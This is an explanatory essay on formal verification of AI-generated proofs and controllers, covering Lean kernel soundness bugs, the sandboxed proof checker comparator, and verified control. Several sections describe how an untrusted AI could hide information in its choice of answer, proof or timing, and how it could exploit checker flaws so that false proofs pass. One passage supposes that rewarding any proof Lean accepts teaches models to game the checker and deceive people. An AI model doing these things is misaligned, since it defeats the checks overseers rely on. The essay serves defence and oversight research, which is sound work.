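Mathematics is the purest case of the pattern. The statement of the theorem is the specification, and the proof is the whole product. Nothing has to run afterwards on a particular machine or in a particular environment, and the theorem stays true even if its users later want something different.

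Mathematicians who use Lean share a library, Mathlib, which contains more than 270,000 theorems and the definitions they depend on. An author can therefore state many new theorems in a few lines, with definitions that other people have already used and tested.

Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that takes a problem written in ordinary language, translates it into Lean, and develops a proof. A separate checker verifies every step, and mathematicians then write an explanation for readers. According to Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, the system has solved some open research problems in about 24 hours.

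In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least ten years, all with Lean proofs. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 at list prices, although OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

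About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. This is weak evidence for Lean, because the three papers shared one mistake. More than half of all the papers had no code, so that mistake could easily have occurred in papers without code by chance. The better argument for Lean is that its kernel checks every step, so a complete formal proof can't depend on a wrong sign.

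### What readers still have to check

If Lean has checked a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms, barring a flaw in Lean's kernel. The reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author, but still has to work out what the formal statement means.

The Lean code that comes with a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a passage from Xena's post about the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything. A reader who saw only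 that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

A formal statement can also look like the right theorem and mean something else. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In other words, however large a number *n* we choose, some such pair lies beyond it. An author might write either of these:

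$$\text{right: } \forall n\, \exists p\; \big(p > n \text{ and } p,\, p+2 \text{ are prime}\big)$$

$$\text{wrong: } \forall n\, \exists p\; \big(\text{if } p > n \text{ then } p,\, p+2 \text{ are prime}\big)$$

The wrong version is trivially true. Since *n* is a non-negative whole number, *p* = 0 is never greater than *n*, so the "if" condition is false and there is nothing left to prove. Lean would accept a one-line proof. Experienced readers would catch this in a statement they could see, but the same mistake could be in a definition that the statement uses, several files away.

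This risk is greater in new areas of mathematics, because Mathlib may not have the definitions yet and the AI may have to write its own. The reader then has to check those definitions too. The methods for auditing program specifications also work here, such as testing a definition on examples with known answers.

Xena concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. As of November, nobody had run such tests systematically on many of the results, including OpenAI's collection. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean specialists, is generally optimistic about AI but warns that a rushed effort to formalize everything would probably "do lasting damage" in the longer term. Poor definitions would be especially harmful, because later proofs build on them.

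Checking is easiest when the mathematician who proved a theorem also formalizes it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. The AI writes the Lean code, and the mathematician only has to read the statement and the definitions, which they know better than anyone.

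## What a passed check does not rule out

Unlike a mathematician formalizing their own theorem, an AI might not be trying to get the proof right, perhaps because its training went wrong or somebody tampered with it. Even if the specification says exactly what people meant and everything around the artifact works as the proof assumes, an untrustworthy AI could choose among the correct answers for reasons of its own, or exploit a flaw in the checker. An artifact with neither problem can still do harm if someone misuses it.

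### Choosing among correct answers

Suppose an AI seats 100 guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. If chains of quarrels link all the guests, only two plans can work, because choosing one guest's table determines everyone else's. But if the guests form 20 such groups with no quarrels between them, each group can swap tables without affecting the others. The checker would then accept any of 2²⁰ correct plans, or about a million.

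If *k* answers would pass, the AI has *k* + 1 options, because it can also decline to answer. Its choice can convey at most

$$\log_2(k+1) \text{ bits}$$

where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The seating plan can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out any combination of four letters.

This hardly matters for a dinner party. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann is concerned with systems that might manipulate anyone who talks to them or copy themselves onto other computers. The proposal is to contain such a system and let out only checked answers. Critics object that it could smuggle something dangerous out inside an answer that passes. Ammann replies that the AI should also have to prove that its answer *y* to a problem *x* is the only one the checker *V* would accept:

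$$V(x,y) = V(x,y') = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; y = y'$$

Then *k* is 1 and the bound falls to one bit. The AI can give the right answer or decline.

For the seating plan, the host could require the alphabetically first guest in each group to sit at the red table. Only one plan would then be valid, and the host would lose nothing.

The AI can also convey information through its choice of proof. The numbers 1071 and 462 have only one greatest common divisor, 21, but infinitely many pairs of integers prove it, such as (−3, 7) and (19, −44). The checker should therefore read the proof, discard it and pass on only the answer. It should discard rejected attempts too, or the AI could convey something through its failures.

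In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complain that a machine-checked proof nobody can read transmits only one bit, "verified" or "not verified". They have argued since 1979 that proofs matter because people read, criticize and learn from them. The complaint is reasonable for mathematics, but Ammann wants an AI that people can't trust to transmit only that one bit. The two aims conflict because any explanation worth reading could take many acceptable forms, and the AI's choice among them could transmit more than one bit.

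Most useful specifications can be met by more than one product. Programmers can rewrite any program in endless ways without changing what it does, and slightly different thrust matrices would dock a spacecraft equally safely. A customer could ask for the alphabetically first program that meets the specification, but the AI would then have to prove that every earlier program fails, which is usually impractical. Ammann's fallback is to limit the AI's choice instead of eliminating it. A proof that at most 1,000 answers would pass caps the information the AI can convey through its choice at just under 10 bits. The cap would be much higher for a large program, which could carry 500 bits if it had 500 independent places where either of two options would work.

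An answer's timing can also carry information. If a question has only one valid answer but the customer can see in which second of an hour it arrived, the AI has 3,600 ways to answer and one way to decline, so its response can carry up to 11.8 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time reduces this to one bit, which is whether the AI answered. Repetition is harder to avoid, since 1,000 questions at one bit each can carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text.

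The bound also measures how much information an AI can convey, not how much its choice matters. If a crew urgently needs a docking program, the AI's refusal to supply one conveys only one bit but could have serious consequences.

### False proofs that passed

The bound assumes that the checker accepts only correct answers. To test this for a proof assistant, people look for a proof of something false, such as 0 = 1. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a hostile AI with a single such proof could "prove" any program safe.

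In March 2026, a test that used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such proofs found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. But people soon found flaws in Lean's kernel too, also using AI. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had discovered using GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved this or found a counterexample. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel.

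On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the flaw. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, as de Moura reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). They released the corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to blind spots that the two kernels shared, but de Moura attributes it to two unrelated bugs. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug but had one of its own, which somebody had reported and fixed a week earlier. The disproof passed only because Kumar used an old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

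In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more flaws, found with the company's internal models. The notes for Lean's releases, including the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), record how other kernels dealt with most of these flaws:

| Fix released | Found by | Protection from other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hulin | Not needed if the official kernel ran in a separate process |
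| 28 July | Kumar | Current nanoda safe, week-old nanoda fooled, lean4lean had the same flaw |
| 21 August | Selsam | Nanoda rejected both false proofs |
| 21 August | Selsam | Nanoda fooled, lean4lean probably safe |
| 21 August | Selsam | Nanoda safe |

Triggering any of Selsam's three flaws takes a deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), so an honest author is very unlikely to do it by accident. DeMillo and Lipton object that a reader of a machine-checked proof must trust the AI that produced it. This objection fails if the kernel is sound, but if the kernel is flawed, it matters a great deal whether the AI was trying to find the flaw.

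### Checking a proof from a hostile source

Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends several precautions.

One safeguard is to restrict the axioms, the statements that a proof may assume without proving them. Otherwise, an AI could assume what it was supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list should contain nothing beyond three standard ones. One of these makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The list also exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean records a gap as an extra axiom.

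Another precaution is to check the proof in a separate process. Lean files can run code while Lean builds them. This lets mathematicians add their own notation or proof-finding tools, but a hostile file could use it to interfere with the kernel. A tool called comparator therefore builds the AI's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, a kernel checks the data, and comparator confirms that the theorem matches a statement a person wrote separately. This would have stopped an attack through Hulin's flaw, but not one through Kumar's.

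Comparator can also run nanoda, so a false proof would have to get past two kernels, but their chances of accepting it aren't independent. If they were, and each kernel had a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular false proof, both would accept it only once in 10,000 cases. The lean4lean developers copied part of the official kernel's design, including the flaw. One of Selsam's flaws was in both the official kernel and nanoda, although different people wrote them. An AI that searches for flaws could also look for a weakness in each kernel and try to combine them in one proof, as in the Collatz disproof, rather than submit false proofs at random.

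Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent kernels are worth the trouble. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down. Paulson prefers an older design that doesn't need stored proofs, because the programming language lets only a small set of rules create theorems. In July, Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. A clear case came three weeks later, when nanoda rejected both false proofs built on one of Selsam's flaws.

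Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in the compiler that turns it into machine instructions could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

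An AI also wrote the proof about con-leche, and the official Lean kernel checked it. A flaw in that kernel could in principle have let through a false proof about its replacement. This seems unlikely because Breitner supervised the work closely, but it would be harder to supervise every AI-written checker that closely.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows how much outside review can matter. AI agents built checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, along with a formal description of what the solvers' queries mean. The description failed four of six independent reviews before it became final, although the agents' own validator had reported complete success in every round. One reviewer produced a false query that the whole system marked as validated and certified.

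DeMillo and Lipton also worry that a false theorem could enter a shared library and make everything built on it unreliable. The risk is real, but people can recheck old proofs whenever someone fixes a kernel, and checking all of Mathlib takes less than two minutes. Artifacts have an advantage over direct actions because people can recheck them later with a better checker, though this may come too late if they have already used the artifact.

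These precautions make it much harder for a false proof to pass, but they depend on the sandbox being secure, Lean's logic being sound, and no flaw or combination of flaws defeating every kernel. Nobody knows how many flaws remain. AI has made them easier to find, which helps whoever looks first, whether attacker or defender.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator and be wrong, and that experienced Lean users who discuss it will need at least 48 hours to find out why. Max and Thomas, both practitioners, have bet $256 on the outcome. Labs have a strong incentive to train models on proofs that Lean can check automatically. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof, exploiting a flaw earns the same reward as solving the problem. Max fears that this could teach models to deceive people as well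 as get past checkers.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools, also expects more flaws and more cheating, but thinks experts would catch the proof sooner. Comparator's exported data can't run code, so experts can safely examine it in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel usually looks strange in at least one of them. For example, writing Kumar's faulty definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

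The bet concerns a proof of a significant result, which people would examine closely. A false proof that routine software is safe would attract much less attention, and experts might not look at it. For ordinary artifacts, running several kernels every time is therefore safer than counting on someone to notice a false proof.

### Correct artifacts with harmful uses

The docking specification limits thrust and forbids collisions but has no condition on who owns the target, so a program that meets it could dock just as smoothly with a satellite whose owner had refused permission. Similarly, a verified encryption routine works equally well in a messaging app and in software that locks a hospital's files for ransom.

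The false Lean proofs are another example. Anyone can check a file that makes Lean accept 0 = 1 by running it. Lean's developers can use the file to fix the kernel, but someone else could use it to pass off false proofs. Kumar's file was public for three days before Gopinathan reported the flaw. Ammann similarly points out that AI tools for finding software bugs are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Ammann proposes replacing vulnerable software with verified software, which would leave attackers fewer bugs to find but would not stop anyone from misusing the verified software.

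A specification can rule out some harmful uses, especially if the person who wants the artifact doesn't write the rules. For packet filters, the operating system's designer set the safety policy, and anyone who wanted to run a filter had to meet it. A company that makes DNA to order could apply its own screening rule to every order, whatever the customer specified. This works when the danger is visible in the artifact, as it may be in the proteins a DNA sequence codes for. It doesn't work for a guidance program if the danger depends on whether the satellite's owner agreed to the visit, because the program doesn't contain that information.

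Someone therefore has to judge the request separately. They need to know who is asking, what that person plans to do and who could get hurt, none of which is covered by a proof of correctness. People may also treat "verified" as if it meant "approved". To guard against this, an organization could require a second approval from someone who didn't write the specification, and limit that approval to a stated purpose and period. For example, a docking program might be approved for one mission to one station, and any other target would require a new decision.

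The AI could also refuse a harmful request, but people can't rely on an untrustworthy AI to do so. Under the uniqueness rule, the AI's only choice is whether to decline. It can't quietly supply a worse answer instead, so the people who asked at least know when it has declined.

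## Controllers written by AI and verified before use

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads a machine's sensors and steers the machine in real time. A large AI model could steer the machine directly, choosing each command as it goes. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in robots, vehicles and other physical systems, describes the trend as "rising intelligence alongside falling guarantees".

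The alternative, as with the docking program, is to have the large model design a small controller in advance. A checker uses a mathematical model of the machine to prove that the controller is safe, and the controller then runs without the large model. The large model can fail many times, because only the final version reaches the machine.

### A steel mill

In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a heated slab of steel between rollers several times until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to squeeze, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write this controller as a short Python program for a simulated mill. In each round the model proposed three strategies, picked one and wrote the code. A physics simulator ran the program on eight test jobs and returned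 detailed results for the next round. Thirty rounds typically took 40 minutes. The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple controller that the researchers wrote by hand.

They then audited 174 of the programs. The solver Z3 proved that each one never squeezes the slab past its target thickness, exceeds the permitted squeeze or outputs a negative squeeze. The audit usually took a twentieth of a second per program.

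But the best program got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres and had reached 5.400015. The remaining 3.400015 millimetres was slightly more than the 3.4 the mill allowed in one squeeze, so the program didn't make its finishing pass. Instead, it requested a squeeze of half a millimetre, which the simulated mill ignored as too small, and it repeated the request until the job ended. All three safety properties held throughout, because the slab stayed the same thickness and so never got too thin. One more line in the specification, requiring a squeeze large enough to take effect whenever one is possible, would have caught the problem.

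The audit tool had faults too. An early version produced invalid proofs that 63 programs squeeze thicker slabs at least as hard as thinner ones, because it was not analysing the code it was supposed to. The best program violates that property. Siboni and colleagues fixed the tool before reporting their results.

The proofs also covered only the program's commands. Whether a squeeze overloads the mill depends on how the steel responds. In 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded the force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 for the handwritten program. To prove how the machine will behave, engineers need a model of it and an argument that covers every later step as well as the next one.

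### A region the machine never leaves

Suppose a craft has to stay within one metre of a fixed point. Once a second the controller reads the craft's position *x* and commands a shift *u*, while the wind adds a push *w* of at most 0.1 metres. The controller always corrects half the error:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,x(t), \qquad |w(t)| \le 0.1$$

The next position is therefore half the current one plus the wind. If the craft is within one metre, its next position is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres away. The same argument applies to every later step, so the craft never leaves the interval, from any starting point within it and under any pattern of wind within the limit.

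Engineers call such an interval an invariant set. In general, let *f* give the machine's next state, let π be the controller and let *W* contain every disturbance that the model allows. A set *S* is invariant if

$$x \in S \text{ and } w \in W \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x), w) \in S$$

A machine is safe if some invariant set contains all its starting states and no unsafe ones. Chan and Mitra's tools for the docking program followed a region of states forward in time, and over long time windows that region grew too large for a proof. Checking that a set is invariant requires looking at only one step of the machine's run, however long the run lasts.

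Finding the right set is harder. The craft is safe within 0.1 metres of the point, but that smaller interval isn't invariant, because the wind can push the craft from 0.1 to 0.15. Any interval that reaches at least 0.2 metres each way works. When several variables affect one another, the right set can have a complicated shape.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate describes the region with a function *B* that is negative or zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. For a machine that moves continuously according to $\dot{x} = f(x)$, the function must also be falling wherever it equals zero:

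$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ at the start}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ if unsafe}, \qquad \nabla B(x)\cdot f(x) < 0 \text{ wherever } B(x) = 0$$

To become unsafe, the machine would have to cross the line where *B* is zero while *B* is rising, which the last condition rules out. A machine that moves in steps could jump over the line, so the usual condition for such machines is that *B* never increases from one step to the next.

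Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example in which a language model wrote both the controller and the certificate. The machine has two variables and accepts two commands, each between −1 and 1:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 + u_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1+\cos x_1)x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_2$$

It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed

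$$u_1 = -\frac{x_1}{1+x_1^2}, \qquad u_2 = -\frac{x_2}{1+x_2^2}$$

and a boundary that amounts to $B = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, a circle of radius 1. A checker has to confirm that the commands stay within their limits, that the starting area lies inside the circle, that the forbidden area lies outside it, and that *B* is falling everywhere on the circle. For the last of these, the controller lowers *B* at a rate of at least 1, the coupling between the variables raises it at a rate of at most 0.7, and the remaining term never raises it. So the machine always moves inward at the boundary.

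Solvers settled everything except this last condition. It contains a cosine and its variables are unbounded, so only one solver could attempt it, and that solver timed out. The language model then proved the condition in Lean on the third try.

A barrier keeps a machine out of unsafe states but doesn't make it do its job, which is why the steel program could stall. To prove that a machine settles at a target, engineers use a Lyapunov function *V*. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the machine gets there, like the energy of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

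Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, illustrate the search with a system whose target is the origin:

$$\dot{x} = -x + xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -y$$

The obvious guess, $V = x^2 + y^2$, fails. At the point (10, 2) it is rising, because the state moves away from the origin before it comes back. A bowl that is much steeper in one direction works everywhere within 100 of the origin. With $V = x^2 + 2500y^2$,

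$$\dot{V} = 2x^2(y-1) - 5000y^2$$

Since *y* − 1 is never more than *y*²/4, and *x*² is never more than 10,000, the first term can't outweigh the second. This takes a minute to check, which is less time than it takes to find the number 2,500.

Abate and colleagues automated the search with two programs that take turns. One trains a small neural network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at a sample of points. The other, a solver, searches the whole region for a point where the network violates them and adds that point to the sample. For this system, a network with two hidden neurons passed on the third round. Most networks with one hidden layer took between a fraction of a second and a few minutes, but most with two layers ran out of time once the region's radius reached 100.

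If a disturbance has no firm limit, such as wind that is occasionally very strong, no interval is invariant, but a certificate can still bound the probability of leaving one. A gambler who starts with one pound, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 pounds. Similarly, a certificate can assign each state a value that is never negative and never rises on average as the machine runs. If the machine starts at a value of 1 and every unsafe state has a value of at least 100, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1 percent. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, trained controllers together with certificates of this kind, which also guarantee that the machine reaches its target, and tested the method on three tasks. A follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning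 in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), chains certified controllers for longer tasks.

### Extracting a controller from a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace trained networks with code that copies what the networks learned. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this for simple games using decision trees. A decision tree picks an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

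The network plays first, and a program trains a tree to copy its moves. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead to situations the network never reached. The network supplies the right moves for those situations, and the program trains a new tree on the old and new examples together. The method, called VIPER, gives extra weight to situations where a wrong move would do a lot of damage. This weighting shrank the tree for the Atari game Pong from 7,967 nodes to 769, and the smaller tree still played perfectly.

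The researchers couldn't prove that the tree for Atari Pong always wins, because they had no equations for the game. They could check a simplified version, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. A tree with 31 nodes had a perfect score in that version, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the new tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

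They also extracted a three-node tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but they report no proof about this tree.

Tools can now also verify small networks directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how one leading tool computes limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, splits the region wherever the limits are too loose, and repeats this on graphics processors. The networks are still tiny compared with language models. In the competition described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the task on this kind of stability used a shallow network that flies a drone in two dimensions.

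### Language models as designers

Language models have made it easier to propose controllers and certificates, because they can guess a formula's overall shape as well as its numbers. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 systems, 68 of which need a controller as well as a barrier certificate. A language model looks up a similar solved problem, then proposes formulas. A program tests these at 5,000 points and sends those that pass to solvers. Any failure goes back to the model with the point that caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the full setup, while ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46, respectively. Both models are now well behind the best ones.

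Cao and colleagues found that earlier tools commonly loosened the conditions for verification by leaving out a small area around the target, replacing cosines with simpler formulas, or accepting answers that were only nearly right. Five such tools together verified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. LLM2Cert, which combines solvers with Lean, verified 40 of the same 51. On the full benchmark of 105 systems, it verified 81, compared with 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone.

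Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, used the language model more narrowly, to turn a request such as "settle within three seconds and resist disturbances" into numerical targets. A conventional solver then computes the controller along with a certificate. This setup produced a stabilizing controller for all 14 test systems. However, when a design falls short, another agent can loosen the targets and try again without asking anyone, so the success rate doesn't show whether the controllers met the original requests. It would be safer to have a person approve each change to the targets.

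In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly, without any training. The tool Storm then computed the probability that each network meets its requirement by checking every situation the network could reach in a model of its task. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. All six taxi networks did so with certainty, but two always failed when Gross added a third job.

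In another experiment, Gross required that the taxi never carry a passenger when its fuel is low. One network always met this rule. The language model then edited the network to raise the share of situations in which it chose the best possible move from 38 to 98 percent, but the new version always broke the rule. Storm detected the violation, and one more edit fixed it. A test that counted only good moves would have ranked the unsafe network above the original.

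| Study | What the language model wrote | Size of the systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | Certificates and controllers | 1 to 8 variables | 90 of 100 systems verified |
| Li and colleagues | Numerical targets for a solver | 2 to 4 variables, all linear | 14 of 14 systems stabilized |
| Siboni and colleagues | Python programs | 10 measurements per step | 3 safety properties proved for 174 of 174 programs |
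| Cao and colleagues | Certificates and controllers | 25 of 105 systems had 5 or more variables | 81 of 105 systems verified |
| Gross | Weights of small networks | Up to 14,551 states | Best possible result in 18 of 18 runs |

The systems are small because the checking work can grow very quickly with the number of variables. If a checker divides each variable's range into 100 pieces, two variables give 10,000 combinations and eight give 10¹⁶. Algebraic proofs like the one for the circle avoid this growth, but somebody has to find them, and language models are getting better at finding them.

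### Keeping the complex controller

A small program may not be able to match a large network at a task such as driving in traffic. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a different arrangement, the simplex architecture, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a small verified program called the decision module switches to a simple verified controller when danger is near.

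The craft in the wind is an example. The simple controller, which corrects half the error, keeps the craft within one metre of the point. The complex controller may command any shift *u*. The decision module adds *u* to the current position and allows the command if the result is at most 0.9 metres from the point, because the wind can move the craft at most another 0.1. Otherwise it uses the simple controller's command. If the craft is at 0.7, the module allows a command of +0.15 but replaces +0.3 with −0.35. This keeps the craft within one metre of the point without anyone having to analyse the complex controller.

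The module has to act before the machine reaches a state from which no controller can save it, such as a car one metre from a wall at full speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The module switches to the simple controller while the machine is still inside that set.

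Fighter aircraft use a version of this architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have also used the architecture in pacemakers and remote-controlled cars. *S3A* proposes running the simple controller and decision module on a separate chip, so that malware in the complex controller can't reach them.

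*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which even the backup controller can be unverified. At each step, the backup controller produces a complete escape plan, and the decision module checks the plan and stores it if it passes. If the next plan fails, the machine follows the stored one. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

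The simplex architecture is better than replacement when the complex controller has skills that nobody can extract, or when its developers update it often, because a new version needs no new proof. But the decision module guarantees only safety. A complex controller that stays inside the interval without ever reaching its target passes every check, whereas engineers can prove that a small replacement also reaches its target. The simplex architecture also requires a backup that is always available and a large model that runs on the machine or stays in contact with it.

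*Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends, as a compromise, letting the language model adjust only the settings of a controller that has already been certified. In the wind example, the controller could correct any fraction of the error from 0.1 to 1.9 and still keep the craft within a metre. A language model could choose a new fraction every second, and any choice would be safe as long as a simple check kept it within that range.

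### Proofs about models and proofs about machines

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that all these proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing. The proofs for verified flight software from HACMS, a US military research programme, were likewise about code.

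In the wind example, the proof contains no error, but its conclusion can fail if its assumption about the wind is false. If the wind can push the craft by 0.6 metres instead of the assumed 0.1, a craft at the edge of the interval can move to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 metres, which is outside it. A steady push of that size carries the craft out even from the centre, through 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.05 metres.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a model never matches the world exactly, but argues that it only has to include everything the real machine might do. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is correct if the temperature stays below 50.

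By the same reasoning, the craft's designers don't need to predict the wind. They could allow pushes of up to 0.5 metres, and the proof would still work, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1. If they keep the limit at 0.1 metres, the craft stays inside the interval even if badly calibrated thrusters deliver anything from 0.2 to 3.8 times the commanded shift. The proof also covers every starting point in the interval, so it doesn't need the detailed data on initial conditions that Dickson says guarantees require.

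The reply is logically correct, but widening the model leaves fewer controllers that can be verified. This controller can't handle pushes above 0.5, and one that corrects the whole error can handle pushes up to 1. Beyond that no controller works, because the wind alone can carry the craft out from the centre. If the designers include every wind they can imagine, they can't prove anything, so they have to set a limit, and they need measurements to know whether it is high enough.

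Ammann's example shows how hard this can be. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to play matches against people. But nobody has proved how far the springs' behavior can differ from that of real rubber. Ammann suggests a runtime monitor, a program that checks data from the running machine and switches to a backup when the data stop matching the model.

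Several of the proofs above don't meet Ammann's condition. Bastani and colleagues proved that their pole stays up for ten steps, but they used a linear approximation of its motion that leaves out some of a real pole's behavior. Gross's network for crossing a frozen lake has an 82 percent probability of reaching its goal, but only if the ice is exactly as slippery as the model assumes. Cao and colleagues proved the exact conditions for the equations they were given, and someone else has to show that a real machine obeys those equations.

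Dickson is therefore right that a proof can't replace evidence about the world, but it does narrow the evidence people need. The craft's owner has to find out how hard the wind blows and how accurate the thrusters are, but doesn't have to test the controller in every situation.

### How model errors add up

Suppose the owner measures the wind 3,000 times and never sees a push above 0.1 metres. By the rule for clean test records, the owner can be 95 percent confident that stronger pushes occur in fewer than one second in 1,000. But errors compound over many steps, as they did for the docking program. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the assumption, the chance that it holds for 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, is

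$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Over 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, the chance of failure per step has to be about 1 in 100,000, and confirming that takes about 300,000 measurements with no failures.

A single strong gust rarely pushes the craft out of the interval, so the designers can prove a stronger guarantee by including gusts in the model. Suppose gusts of up to 0.8 metres occur independently in one second out of 1,000, and all other pushes stay below 0.1 metres. A craft within 0.4 metres of the point can take one such gust and still be at most 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 metre away. After two calm seconds it is back within 0.4 metres, so it can leave the interval only if a second gust arrives within two seconds of the first. The chance of that over 1,000 seconds is at most about 0.2 percent, which raises the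 guarantee from 37 to 99.8 percent for the same craft and controller.

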